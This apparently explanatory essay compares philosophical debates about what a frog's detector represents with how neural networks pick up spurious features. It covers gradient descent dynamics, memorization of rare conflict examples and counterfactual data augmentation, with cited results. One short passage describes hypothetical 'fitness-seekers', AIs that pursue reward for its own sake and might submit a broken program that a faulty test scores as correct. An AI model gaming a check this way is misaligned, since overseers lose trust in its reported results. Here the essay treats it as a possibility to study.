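The toy also differs from the classifier in where the correlation lies. A green ball is itself small, and the heart that pumps is itself the heart that thumps. In the classifier, shape and colour go together in the pictures, but the dispositions to respond to them can occur in different networks, since one network could respond to shape alone and another to colour alone. Fodor's fly-catching frog is therefore a closer comparison than the toy.

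### The target-of-selection argument

Philosophers discuss the frog because of *teleological theories of content*, according to which a signal in the frog's brain represents whatever evolution selected its visual system for detecting. Leopard frogs flick out their tongues at small dark things that pass at the right distance and speed, and they cannot distinguish a fly from a pellet. Real frogs eat other animals too, but philosophers usually pretend that they eat only flies. The signal could represent a fly, a dark moving thing or food, and each answer seems to fit the frog's evolutionary history equally well.

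The most common reply is the *target-of-selection argument*. If the black dots had been pellets instead of flies, frogs would not have evolved a detector for them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. The connection with flies is therefore more robust than the connection with dots, so evolution selected the detector for detecting flies. Kim Sterelny reached this conclusion, but Ruth Millikan used the same kind of argument to conclude that the frog represents food, since flies matter to it only because they are food.

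Goode and Griffiths (1995) extended the argument in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*. If food had not enhanced fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By the same reasoning, the frog represents a "fitness-enhancing thing", and so does every other animal with an evolved detector, whatever it detects, which is absurd.

Goode and Griffiths thought the argument wrongly treated properties at different levels of explanation as rivals. If a machine lets only red balls through, it selects both for being red and for being coloured, and it would be silly to ask which is the real target. They thought the indeterminacy was real but harmless, because "fly" suits ecology, "moving dot" suits neuroanatomy and "fitness-enhancing thing" suits population genetics.

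Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, argues that both sides misapply Sober's distinction. We cannot test redness and colour separately, because nothing can be red without being coloured. But something can be a fly without enhancing fitness, or a dark moving thing without being a fly, so the point about levels does not stop us from comparing the properties in the frog's case.

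Artiga objects that the target-of-selection argument changes too much. To test whether polar bears' coats evolved for warmth or weight, we imagine a coat that is warm but light and ask whether evolution would still have produced it. We change one property of the coat and leave the outcome and its other causes alone. But if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs with their present eyes would have starved, so the argument has to give the frogs different eyes as well. This changes the outcome it was supposed to explain.

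Sober's distinction also separates causes from non-causes, but all the candidates for what the frog detects were causes. The flies were dark and moving, which made the frogs snap, and nutritious, which kept the frogs alive. Artiga adds that the counterfactuals depend on irrelevant facts. If flies had lacked a certain protein, frogs might have evolved to catch another animal that contained it, unless that animal was too fast or poisonous. The speed of that other animal seems irrelevant to what frogs are detecting now.

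Artiga's point about causes seems right, and it applies to the classifier, where responding to either shape or colour lowers the loss. If we say that training would have produced a shape detector had colour been uninformative, we are describing a different training run with a different result.

Karen Neander's solution is that evolution could not have selected a visual system for a sensitivity it never had (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, 2004). Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, so on her view the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing. Likewise, if no network in a training run ever responded to shape, the run cannot have selected for that response. But when a network can respond to both shape and colour, we cannot use this argument to determine which response the run selected for.

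### Whatever gets low loss

A similar reduction applies to machine learning. Training strengthened the response to shape because it lowered the loss, and would have strengthened a different response if that had lowered the loss instead. So training seems to select for *whatever gets low loss*, rather than for shape or colour. This is true of any successful training run, so we can't use it to predict what a particular network will do.

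Training can select for both a disposition and low loss, because low loss is usually a consequence of the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake. This let them move to higher ground and reach richer pasture, which helped them survive and reproduce. The altered haemoglobin was favoured for all of these effects. Similarly, responding to shape gives the right label, which gives a low loss.

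In one case, the description does name a rival. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* includes "fitness-seekers" among the possible results of training, meaning AIs that pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A frog cannot detect fitness, but an AI might work out what earns reward and aim for that. This would be a separate disposition, and it could lead to different behaviour from doing the intended task. For example, if a faulty test gives full marks to a broken program, a fitness-seeker might submit the broken program.

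### What the reward mechanism settles

Fodor conceded that the structure of the toy determines which property it sorts by. The mechanism that computes a reward is often a short piece of code, so perhaps we can find the target of training by reading it. Suppose a game gives a reward when the agent touches a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The code does not refer to the right-hand end. If the coin had been somewhere else, an agent that ran past it to the end would have received no reward.

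This settles which events earn a reward, but not which disposition training selected for. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right both touch the coin in every training level, so the code rewards them equally. The toy's holes sort the balls directly by size, whereas the reward code responds to an event that either disposition can cause. Similarly, a frog's stomach gets nutrients from flies and none from pellets, but this doesn't tell us which of the two the frog's eyes pick out.

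If the coins had been in various places, training might have produced an agent that headed for coins, but that does not show what training selected for in the levels the agent actually played. A reply based on this possibility would repeat the target-of-selection argument, so Artiga's objection applies to it too.

When a network learns from labelled pictures, the origin of the labels matters even less. If every cow is on grass and no other animal is, someone who looks only at the animals will produce the same labels as someone who looks only at the grass. Training would go the same way in either case, so the labeller's method cannot determine which disposition training selects for.

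### A criterion

The mechanism does matter when the dispositions lead to different results in a case that actually occurs. Call two features F and G, and suppose that one network responds to F and another to G. The average training loss of a network on n examples is

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

If the two networks give the same scores to all n examples, every term in the sum is the same for both, and so is the average. A difference in loss then cannot explain why training produced one network and not the other, because there is no difference. This gives a criterion:

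**Training selects for responding to F over responding to G only if the two dispositions make different losses in training.**

While shape and colour coincide, training can select for responding to each of them, since each response lowers the loss compared with guessing, but it doesn't select for one over the other. The same criterion works for rewards if we treat a lower reward as a higher loss. Heading for the coin and heading right earn the same reward in every training level, so training doesn't select for either over the other.

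Training may still favour one of them for other reasons, as it favoured colour in the classifier because of its larger numbers. At each step, a small increase in the colour weight lowered the loss more than an equal increase in the shape weight. That advantage depends only on the scale of the numbers, so it is better to compare dispositions that produce equally strong scores than to call this selection for colour. A colour weight of 0.5 and a shape weight of 1 give the same loss, and if gradient descent finds one more easily, that is a bias in the search. Evolution has such biases too, since one of two equally fit traits may spread because the mutation for it occurs more often.

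Selection requires a difference in loss, but that difference is not enough. If pellets sometimes flew past the frogs in the wild, a frog that could tell them from flies would have wasted less effort. But if no such frog ever existed, evolution did not select for snapping at flies over snapping at dots. Similarly, a network may never develop the better response, or training may stop before the difference in loss has had much effect.

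The difference also has to occur in training. If we show a finished network a cow on a beach, its answer may reveal whether it responds to the cow or the grass. But the network was not trained on that picture, so the picture cannot have helped select either response.

Training data can separate two features only if it includes examples where those two features differ. Pictures of cows on beaches can separate responding to cows from responding to grass, but not from responding to horns, if all the cows have them. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga uses a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes to distinguish two sources of such ambiguity. First, the mosquito has several properties, such as being small and nutritious. Second, there are several stages between the mosquito and the dragonfly's response, including the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye. Colour and shape are an example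 of the first kind. The second kind arises because a network receives only pixels, so it might respond to cows or to any pattern of pixels that cows usually produce. A picture of a realistic plastic cow, labelled "not a cow", could help to separate these two.

To apply the criterion to shape and colour, suppose that one training example in a hundred is a conflict example, in which colour indicates the wrong class. The classifier with a shape weight of 1 and no colour weight has a loss of 0.313 on every example. The classifier with a colour weight of 0.5 and no shape weight has the same loss on 99 of them, but a loss of 1.313 on the conflict example. Their average losses are now 0.313 and 0.323, so training can select for responding to shape rather than colour, though the difference is only 0.01.

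## What a few counterexamples do to gradient descent

With one conflict example in a hundred, responding to colour gave a slightly higher loss than responding to shape. Suppose there are now ten in a hundred. Shape still equals y in every training example, while colour equals 2y in 90% of them and −2y in the rest. The classifier with a shape weight of 1 still has a loss of 0.313 on every example, but the one with a colour weight of 0.5 now averages 0.413, so shape is the better feature. Gradient descent still learns colour faster, and a network that can memorize individual examples may keep relying on colour.

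### Colour grows faster at first

When both weights are zero, every margin is zero, and a small increase in an example's margin lowers its loss by half as much. The pull on each weight is therefore half the average of the label times the feature:

shape: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

colour: 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.8

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step brings the shape weight to 0.05 and the colour weight to 0.08. A conflict example, which is the kind that could teach the classifier to ignore colour, then has a margin of 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11, and its loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

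If colour agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the initial pull on colour is 2p − 1, which exceeds the pull on shape when p is above 75%. When p is 50%, the pull on colour is zero and stays zero throughout training. While the colour weight is zero, examples whose colour agrees with the label have the same margin as those whose colour disagrees, so their pulls on colour cancel at every step.

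*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a theorem with the same condition. A network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if that feature's strength, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeds the strength of the intended feature. In the example, the product is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the intended feature's strength is 1. The paper also proves that the expected loss on conflict examples at first rises above log 2, or 0.69, the loss of a classifier that has learned nothing.

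The proof relies on an approximation for very wide networks, but Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order in an ordinary network. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. During training they showed the network whole pictures, birds alone and backgrounds alone. Its response to the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than its response to the birds.

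### A slow correction

Colour's head start does not determine where the weights end up. To find the maximum-margin weights, we need the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

ordinary examples: shape weight + 2 × colour weight ≥ 1

conflict examples: shape weight − 2 × colour weight ≥ 1

Any nonzero colour weight lowers the margin on one of the two kinds of example, so the shape weight has to grow to compensate. The smallest weights that keep the margin are therefore 1 for shape and 0 for colour. A single conflict example is enough to produce this result, however many ordinary examples there are.

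Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) started from the same observation in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found it puzzling. Photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand seem to have this structure, since the animal's shape always identifies it and a few photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. By this argument, a classifier trained on them should ignore the background, but real classifiers still use it.

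Part of their answer is that training takes very long to get there. These are approximate values for the running example, with 10% conflict examples and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Steps | Shape weight | Colour weight | Margin on ordinary examples | Margin on conflict examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.32 |
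| 100 | 1.56 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.57 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 0.001 |

The classifier gets every conflict example wrong for about the first 90 steps. By then the loss on ordinary examples is small, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the conflict examples, which push the shape weight up and the colour weight down. But the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so the colour weight built up early never disappears. Nagarajan and colleagues show that under a closely related loss, e^(−margin), the colour weight cannot rise above ln(p/(1 − p)) divided by twice the size of the colour feature. Here that limit is ln(9)/4, or 0.55. With the logistic loss, the weight rises above this value and then returns to it.

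Meanwhile, the shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues prove this for gradient descent in general. They show that the loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, while the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of only 1/log t. In the table, the loss drops about tenfold with each tenfold increase in steps from 100 onwards. After 10,000 steps the colour weight is still 9% of the shape weight, and halving that ratio would take about six million steps.

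A leftover of this size is harmless on conflict examples like those in training, but it could cause errors if the colours were much stronger. On a conflict example with a colour ten times as strong as usual, the classifier in the last row would get a margin of 6.4 − 11 = −4.6.

To test whether neural networks have the same problem, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each picture in a set, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't. They trained one network on this balanced set and another on a set with the matching copies duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which weights have the maximum margin, so any difference had to come from the path of training. The network trained on the duplicates relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. Adding pictures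 whose spurious feature matches the label can therefore make a network worse on conflict examples, even when the added pictures are only duplicates.

Deeper networks seem to keep the spurious feature too. When LaBonte and Muthukumar made conflict examples common enough in simulations of their two-layer network, it took about 500 steps for several units to learn the pair of inputs that determines the right answer. Other units kept responding to the third input, which usually but not always matches that answer. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that the spurious feature also persists at high correlations, even when the network has confidently learned the intended feature, and that retraining on more balanced data shrinks the leftover weights.

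The share of conflict examples also affects how quickly the intended feature catches up. In a simplified model of a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that once the spurious feature has levelled off, the response to the pair grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of conflict examples. The rate is 0.40 when q is 10% and 0.09 when q is 1%, so learning the intended feature takes more than four times as long at 1%.

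### Memorizing the exceptions

So far the classifier could only get a conflict example right by using shape. A real photograph also contains details that appear in no other picture, such as the position of a twig. A large enough network can use these details to memorize the picture's label, which changes both the final weights and how long training takes to reach them.

The following illustration is invented and is simpler than any published model. Each training example has one private input, which equals 4 in that example and 0 in all others. The weight on a private input can be positive or negative, so it can raise or lower that example's score, but it doesn't affect any other example's score. There are m conflict examples and a very large number of ordinary ones.

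Call the shape weight s and the colour weight c. Memorizing the ordinary examples would take a separate weight for each, whereas a small increase in s or c helps all of them at once. With 1,000 ordinary examples, each of their private weights would be below 0.002, so we can ignore them. The ordinary examples then need

s + 2c = 1, so s = 1 − 2c

For a conflict example, colour counts against the right answer, and a private weight of size k makes up the difference:

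s − 2c + 4k = 1

Replacing s with 1 − 2c gives 1 − 4c + 4k = 1, so k = c. Each conflict example needs a private weight exactly as large as the colour weight. The sum of squared weights is therefore

(1 − 2c)² + c² + mc² = 1 − 4c + (5 + m)c²

This is smallest where its slope, −4 + 2(5 + m)c, is zero:

c = 2/(5 + m) and s = (m + 1)/(m + 5)

A new conflict example has none of the private details that the classifier memorized, so its score in the direction of the right answer is only

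s − 2c = (m − 3)/(m + 5)

| Conflict examples in training | Shape weight | Colour weight | Each private weight | Score on a new conflict example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | none | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The top row shows the classifier trained on perfectly correlated features. With one conflict example in training, the classifier gets every training example right and every new conflict example wrong. With three, it ties on new conflict examples, and with five it gets them right.

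Each further conflict example adds another c² to the penalty for keeping a colour weight of c, so colour eventually loses. The number needed depends on how easy the examples are to memorize. If the private inputs had size 1 instead of 4, one conflict example would be enough. If they had size 8, the tie would come at twelve conflict examples.

In this illustration, the share of conflict examples in the training data affects how fast the classifier learns but not its final weights, which depend on the number of conflict examples. Five among a thousand ordinary examples are eventually enough, but early in training the colour weight would still be nearly twice the shape weight, and a classifier stopped at that point would get new conflict examples wrong.

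With even one conflict example, responding to shape has a lower loss than responding to colour, but the trained classifier may still rely on colour. Colour together with a memorized list of exceptions gives the same margins as shape on every training example, so by the criterion for selection, training cannot select for one over the other. With one conflict example, shape alone needs a sum of squared weights of 1, while a mixture of shape, colour and a memorized exception needs only a third, and gradient descent ends up with the mixture because its weights are smaller.

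Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of cases, and they made it five times as strong as before so that the classifier would learn it faster. The classifier began with the spurious feature and later switched to the intended one when the examples had no unique details. When each example did have unique details, the classifier memorized the conflict examples and never switched. They also prove a version of this result for linear classifiers. If the examples have many unique details and the spurious feature is strong enough, the classifier follows that feature on practically all new examples, even if it agrees with the label only slightly more than half the time.

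### Why the exceptions are cheap to fit

Private inputs are an extreme case of a more general effect, which Nagarajan and colleagues give as the other part of their answer. They found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more pictures, perhaps because a larger set contains more odd cases. Conflict examples are few, so fitting them alone takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole set by the intended feature. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using colour for the majority and fitting the few exceptions separately.

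The invented example has the same gap. Fitting all its data without colour takes a sum of squared weights of about 1, but fitting one conflict example alone takes only 1/17.

Nagarajan and colleagues use this gap to bound the colour weight. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the conflict examples, divided by the size needed to fit the whole set, and let colour be +1 or −1. The colour weight is then at most 1/r − 1. If the conflict examples are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and the colour weight must be zero. As r approaches 0, the colour weight approaches 1, which is enough for a colour flip to change a margin of about 1 to about −1.

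Researchers artificially coloured handwritten digits, varied how often colour agreed with the label in training, and tested maximum-margin classifiers with the colours reversed. Accuracy fell steadily as the agreement in training rose from 50% to 100%.

In their strangest case, most of the photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one. The tint had nothing to do with the label, but accuracy dropped by at least 20% when all the test pictures were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. Balancing a visible feature can therefore leave the label correlated with other features that a network can detect.

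### Larger networks and the rarest examples

If memorizing lets a network keep a spurious feature, networks with more capacity to memorize should do worse on conflict examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by training larger networks on the same data. A network is *overparameterized* when it has far more adjustable weights than it needs to fit every training example.

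They divided the examples into *groups*, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their other dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. Because most blond people in it are women, gender is a spurious feature, and blond men are the smallest group.

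On CelebA, the smallest network's worst-group accuracy was 87.6% in training and 74.4% in testing. As the network grew, its training accuracy reached 100%, but its worst-group accuracy on new pictures fell below 40%, even though average accuracy improved. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used a simpler classifier on top of a fixed network. Worst-group accuracy reached 73.4% with a small version that still made mistakes in training, but no more than 57.6% with versions large enough to make none. The training objective already gave extra weight to the rare groups in all these runs.

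To check that the spurious feature was responsible, they created 3,000 artificial examples in which it agreed with the label 90% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 45% for large ones. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups the same size, large models no longer did worse. So size alone does not cause the problem, and a larger network can even do better on the worst group when the data are balanced.

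Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. They prove this for a linear model whose extra inputs are pure noise, useful only for memorizing. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the conflict examples, while one that uses the intended feature has to memorize every example in which that feature is too noisy to give the right label. When conflict examples are rare and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the intended one, using the spurious feature leaves fewer examples to memorize. In one such setting, with at most one conflict example in about 2,000, worst-group accuracy is at most a third for a large enough model but above three quarters for a model without the extra inputs.

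The proof by Sagawa and colleagues depends on noise in the intended feature, unlike the invented illustration, where shape is always right and colour wins only because it is stronger. Noise probably fits real photographs better, since some birds are partly hidden or hard to identify. The proof also suggests a remedy: throw away ordinary examples so that using the intended feature requires less memorizing. On CelebA, a large network trained on only 3.4% of the data, with groups of equal size, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%.

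When the intended feature is noisy, ignoring the spurious feature can also reduce accuracy. If the animal is hard to see, the grass is real evidence that it is a cow. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on new data like the training data. A designer who picks the model with the best average accuracy on such data may therefore pick one that relies more on the grass.

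### Signs of memorization in trained networks

A network with low accuracy on held-out conflict examples may have memorized the ones in its training set, or it may have got those wrong too. Bayat and colleagues looked for memorization more directly by estimating how much less probability the network would have given a picture's correct label if that picture had been left out of training. On Waterbirds, the difference was larger for pictures with an unusual background, such as waterbirds on land.

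They also changed the training loss to emphasize examples that a separate model not trained on them got wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, and estimated memorization fell and became more even. This supports their explanation, although emphasizing hard examples could help even if memorization were not the cause.

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared a Waterbirds network's accuracy on pictures from its training set with its accuracy on new ones:

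| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

The gap is 12 to 13 percentage points for the conflict groups and less than 1.5 for the others. You et al. then switched off the one to three units to which each group's loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the conflict groups but by no more than about 2 in the others, while test accuracy remained fairly stable, as expected if a few units stored facts about particular pictures.

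But this network got more than half of the landbirds on water wrong even in training, so memorization can explain the 12-point gap but not most of the mistakes. In those cases the network relied on the background without memorizing the exceptions, as the simple classifier did in its first 90 steps. Longer training might correct these mistakes by teaching the network to use the intended feature, or it might only lead the network to memorize the pictures. Training accuracy would rise either way, so a designer needs new conflict examples to tell which happened.

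## Editing examples: counterfactual data augmentation

A designer who needs new conflict examples can make them by editing existing examples. The designer changes one feature of an example, keeps everything else the same, and adds the result to the training data with whatever label now fits. Researchers call this *counterfactual data augmentation* because each new example shows what the original would have been like if one thing about it had been different.

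### Two kinds of edit

A *label-flipping* edit changes the intended feature, so the label has to change too. A *label-preserving* edit changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. Suppose that the training data contain only objects A and B, in which shape and colour go together as before. Either kind of edit produces the two missing cases:

| Case | Shape | Colour | Label | How to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
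| A | +1 | +2 | +1 | original |
| B | −1 | −2 | −1 | original |
| C | −1 | +2 | −1 | change A's shape and label, or only B's colour |
| D | +1 | −2 | +1 | change B's shape and label, or only A's colour |

In A and B, colour is enough to determine the label. Over all four cases, shape always matches the label but colour matches it only half the time, so gradient descent never moves the colour weight from zero. With so many conflict examples, a network would also gain nothing by using colour and memorizing the exceptions.

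The two kinds of edit give the same result here only because the objects have just two features. Suppose size also matches the label in A and B. Changing A's shape and label keeps its colour and size, so both now occur with the opposite label. This breaks both correlations, even if the designer never noticed size. Changing A's colour breaks only the colour correlation. Designers who use label-preserving edits therefore have to know the spurious feature in advance. With label-flipping edits, they only need to know the intended feature, but they have to change all of it and no other feature.

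Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that label-flipping edits help when a model ignores changes that affect the correct label, and label-preserving edits help when it reacts to irrelevant changes.

### Revised film reviews

In the best-known early test, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive. They paid online workers to edit each review by hand, reversing its sentiment, and so its label, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Quality checks left 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing, each with one revised version.

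Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on different mixtures of the data. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier based on word counts, and of BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of other text:

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
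| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| about 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones, and doubling the number of original reviews hardly helped. Adding revised reviews to the original training set raised its accuracy on revised reviews by 36 points. Compared with training on the same total number of reviews, all original, this lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points for the linear classifier and 1.7 for BERT.

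When trained on the original reviews, the linear classifier weighted "horror" as evidence of a negative review and "romantic" as evidence of a positive one. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so in the combined data the words occurred about equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label.

The revised test reviews came from the same workers and instructions as the revised training reviews, so text from other sources is a better test. On Yelp reviews, the linear classifier trained on both original and revised reviews got 87.6% right, compared with 81.8% for the one trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 89.4%. Kaushik and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier on three outside sources, and the edited data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

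They also edited sentence pairs for *natural language inference*, in which a model classifies a first sentence (the premise) as entailing a second (the hypothesis), contradicting it or leaving it open. People who write hypotheses for these datasets fall into habits, so a network can often predict the right label without the premise. The workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, which gave 6,664 new training pairs. When they revised the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels. A network given only the hypotheses labeled 60% of the original test pairs correctly after training on 8,300 original examples, but 44% after training on the same number of examples from the combined original and revised data. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%.

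### Why a classifier uses genre at all

If the sentiment of a review determines its label, it isn't obvious why a classifier would also use the genre. One explanation is that it detects sentiment imperfectly. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show how this works in a small linear model. A hidden common cause affects two features, and only the first of them affects the label:

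first feature = common cause + noise

second feature = common cause + noise

label = first feature + noise

A regression of the label on both features gives them weights of 1 and 0, as it should. Now suppose that the learner sees the first feature only with a measurement error of variance v. If the common cause and the noise terms all have a variance of 1, their formulas reduce to

weight on the first feature = 3 / (3 + 2v)

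weight on the second feature = v / (3 + 2v)

When v is 1, the weights on the first and second features are 0.6 and 0.2. As v grows, they approach 0 and 0.5. The second feature has no effect on the label, but it helps the learner estimate the true value of the first. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network with an imperfect representation of sentiment is in a similar position.

Changing a review's sentiment but not its genre removes this advantage. Genre then no longer predicts sentiment, so its weight falls to zero even if the classifier measures sentiment badly.

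To test the idea, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the reviews with random ones and retrained a linear classifier. When they replaced the passages people had identified as conveying the sentiment, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp. When they replaced the other words, it fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 on Yelp, as we would expect if some of those words had been misleading. The result for inference was less clear, because noise in the other words lowered accuracy on every dataset, though by much less than noise in the identified passages. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative.

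In this model the text causes the label, as when someone reads a review and rates its sentiment. In the reverse model, the reviewer's opinion is the label and causes the text. An ideal edit breaks the correlation in both cases, but the causal direction matters when a designer has no edited examples and has to use a penalty instead.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what such a penalty should achieve. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

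f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases with probability zero. A label-preserving edit provides a pair of texts on which a designer can train this directly. Many edits are hard to automate, however, so Veitch and colleagues looked for conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy on ordinary, unedited data:

- If the label causes the text, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
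- If the text causes the label, and a common cause links the label to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z over all examples.

Suppose film reviews are labelled with the reviewer's star rating, and the rating causes the text. Suppose also that 80% of the comedies and 40% of the horror films have good ratings. A perfect predictor that ignores genre will predict good ratings at those same rates, so its predictions will be correlated with genre overall. Penalizing that correlation would push the predictor to make mistakes. Among films with the same rating, though, it makes the same prediction for both genres, so it satisfies the condition that applies here.

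The order of text and label is reversed for helpfulness votes on product reviews, because people vote after reading the text. Z is the review's sentiment. Suppose that people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. A mediocre review of a book can then get as many votes as an excellent review of something else. Among reviews with many votes, the positive ones tend to be lower in quality, even if quality and sentiment are unrelated overall. A predictor that uses only quality therefore violates the condition on examples with the same label but satisfies the condition on all examples.

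Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating each condition. In one test, where the label causes the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that their spelling was correlated with the review's score. Swapping the spellings changed only 1.4% of predictions with the right penalty and at least 2.8% with the wrong one, and strong versions of the wrong penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another test, which used real reviews and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than training without a penalty did.

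Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy it and still change its answer on individual texts when Z changes. The designer also has to decide whether the influence of Z is spurious. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful as a result, and an invariant predictor gives up this information even if it is useful everywhere. Editing has the same problem. If someone changes "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" and keeps the number of votes as the label, the label is right only if readers would have voted the same way on the edited review.

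### Edits that change too little

Label-flipping edits have a different weakness. A text usually expresses the intended feature in several ways, and editors may change only one of them. Suppose the premise describes two children eating a pizza and the hypothesis says that two children are eating. An editor can turn the entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same when the label flips. The number is then as uninformative in these edits as a spurious feature, and a classifier trained on them may fail on pairs where only the number is wrong.

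Joshi and He proved for a linear classifier that edits of this kind can be worse than no edits if the edited features make up too small a part of the intended signal. They then sorted the edits in Kaushik and colleagues' inference data by type and trained RoBERTa, a language model, on one type at a time. Each training set contained 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and a comparison set contained 1,400 original pairs. The model trained on edits that inserted words got 79% of new pairs of that type right, compared with 75% for the comparison model. On pairs that differed by a negation, it got 55% right and the comparison model got 69%. Accuracy on data from other sources improved when they included more types of edit without increasing the number of examples.

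Even careful editors seem to miss a lot. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers, and the words the two replaced or inserted overlapped by only about a quarter. For the longest reviews, the overlap was 16%.

The edits can also strengthen another spurious correlation. In the original inference data, hypotheses with words such as "not" are usually contradictions, and Joshi and He found that this was even more common in the edited data. Inserting "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. On artificial test pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, the model trained on edited data got 49.6% right, and the model trained on original data got 57.5%. On natural pairs of the same kind, the figures were 55.7% and 63.3%.

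These problems may explain why the results for inference were worse than those for reviews. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited pairs helped on outside data, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edits may also help better models less. In Joshi and He's comparison on outside data, the edited data made little difference to BERT but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

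More edits are not always better. *CREST* (2023) tested machine-written edits of film reviews. Adding edits equal in number to 4% of the full dataset improved accuracy on every outside dataset, and by more than human edits did. Accuracy on those datasets had begun to fall when the edits reached 85%, but it rose again when every training example had an edited version.

### Traces of the editor

In the table of four cases, colour gives the right label for the two original objects and the wrong label for the two edited ones. A network that could recognize edited objects could therefore follow colour on the originals and choose the opposite label on the edited ones. It would get all four right without using shape, so by the criterion for selection, training would not have to favour shape over this more complicated rule.

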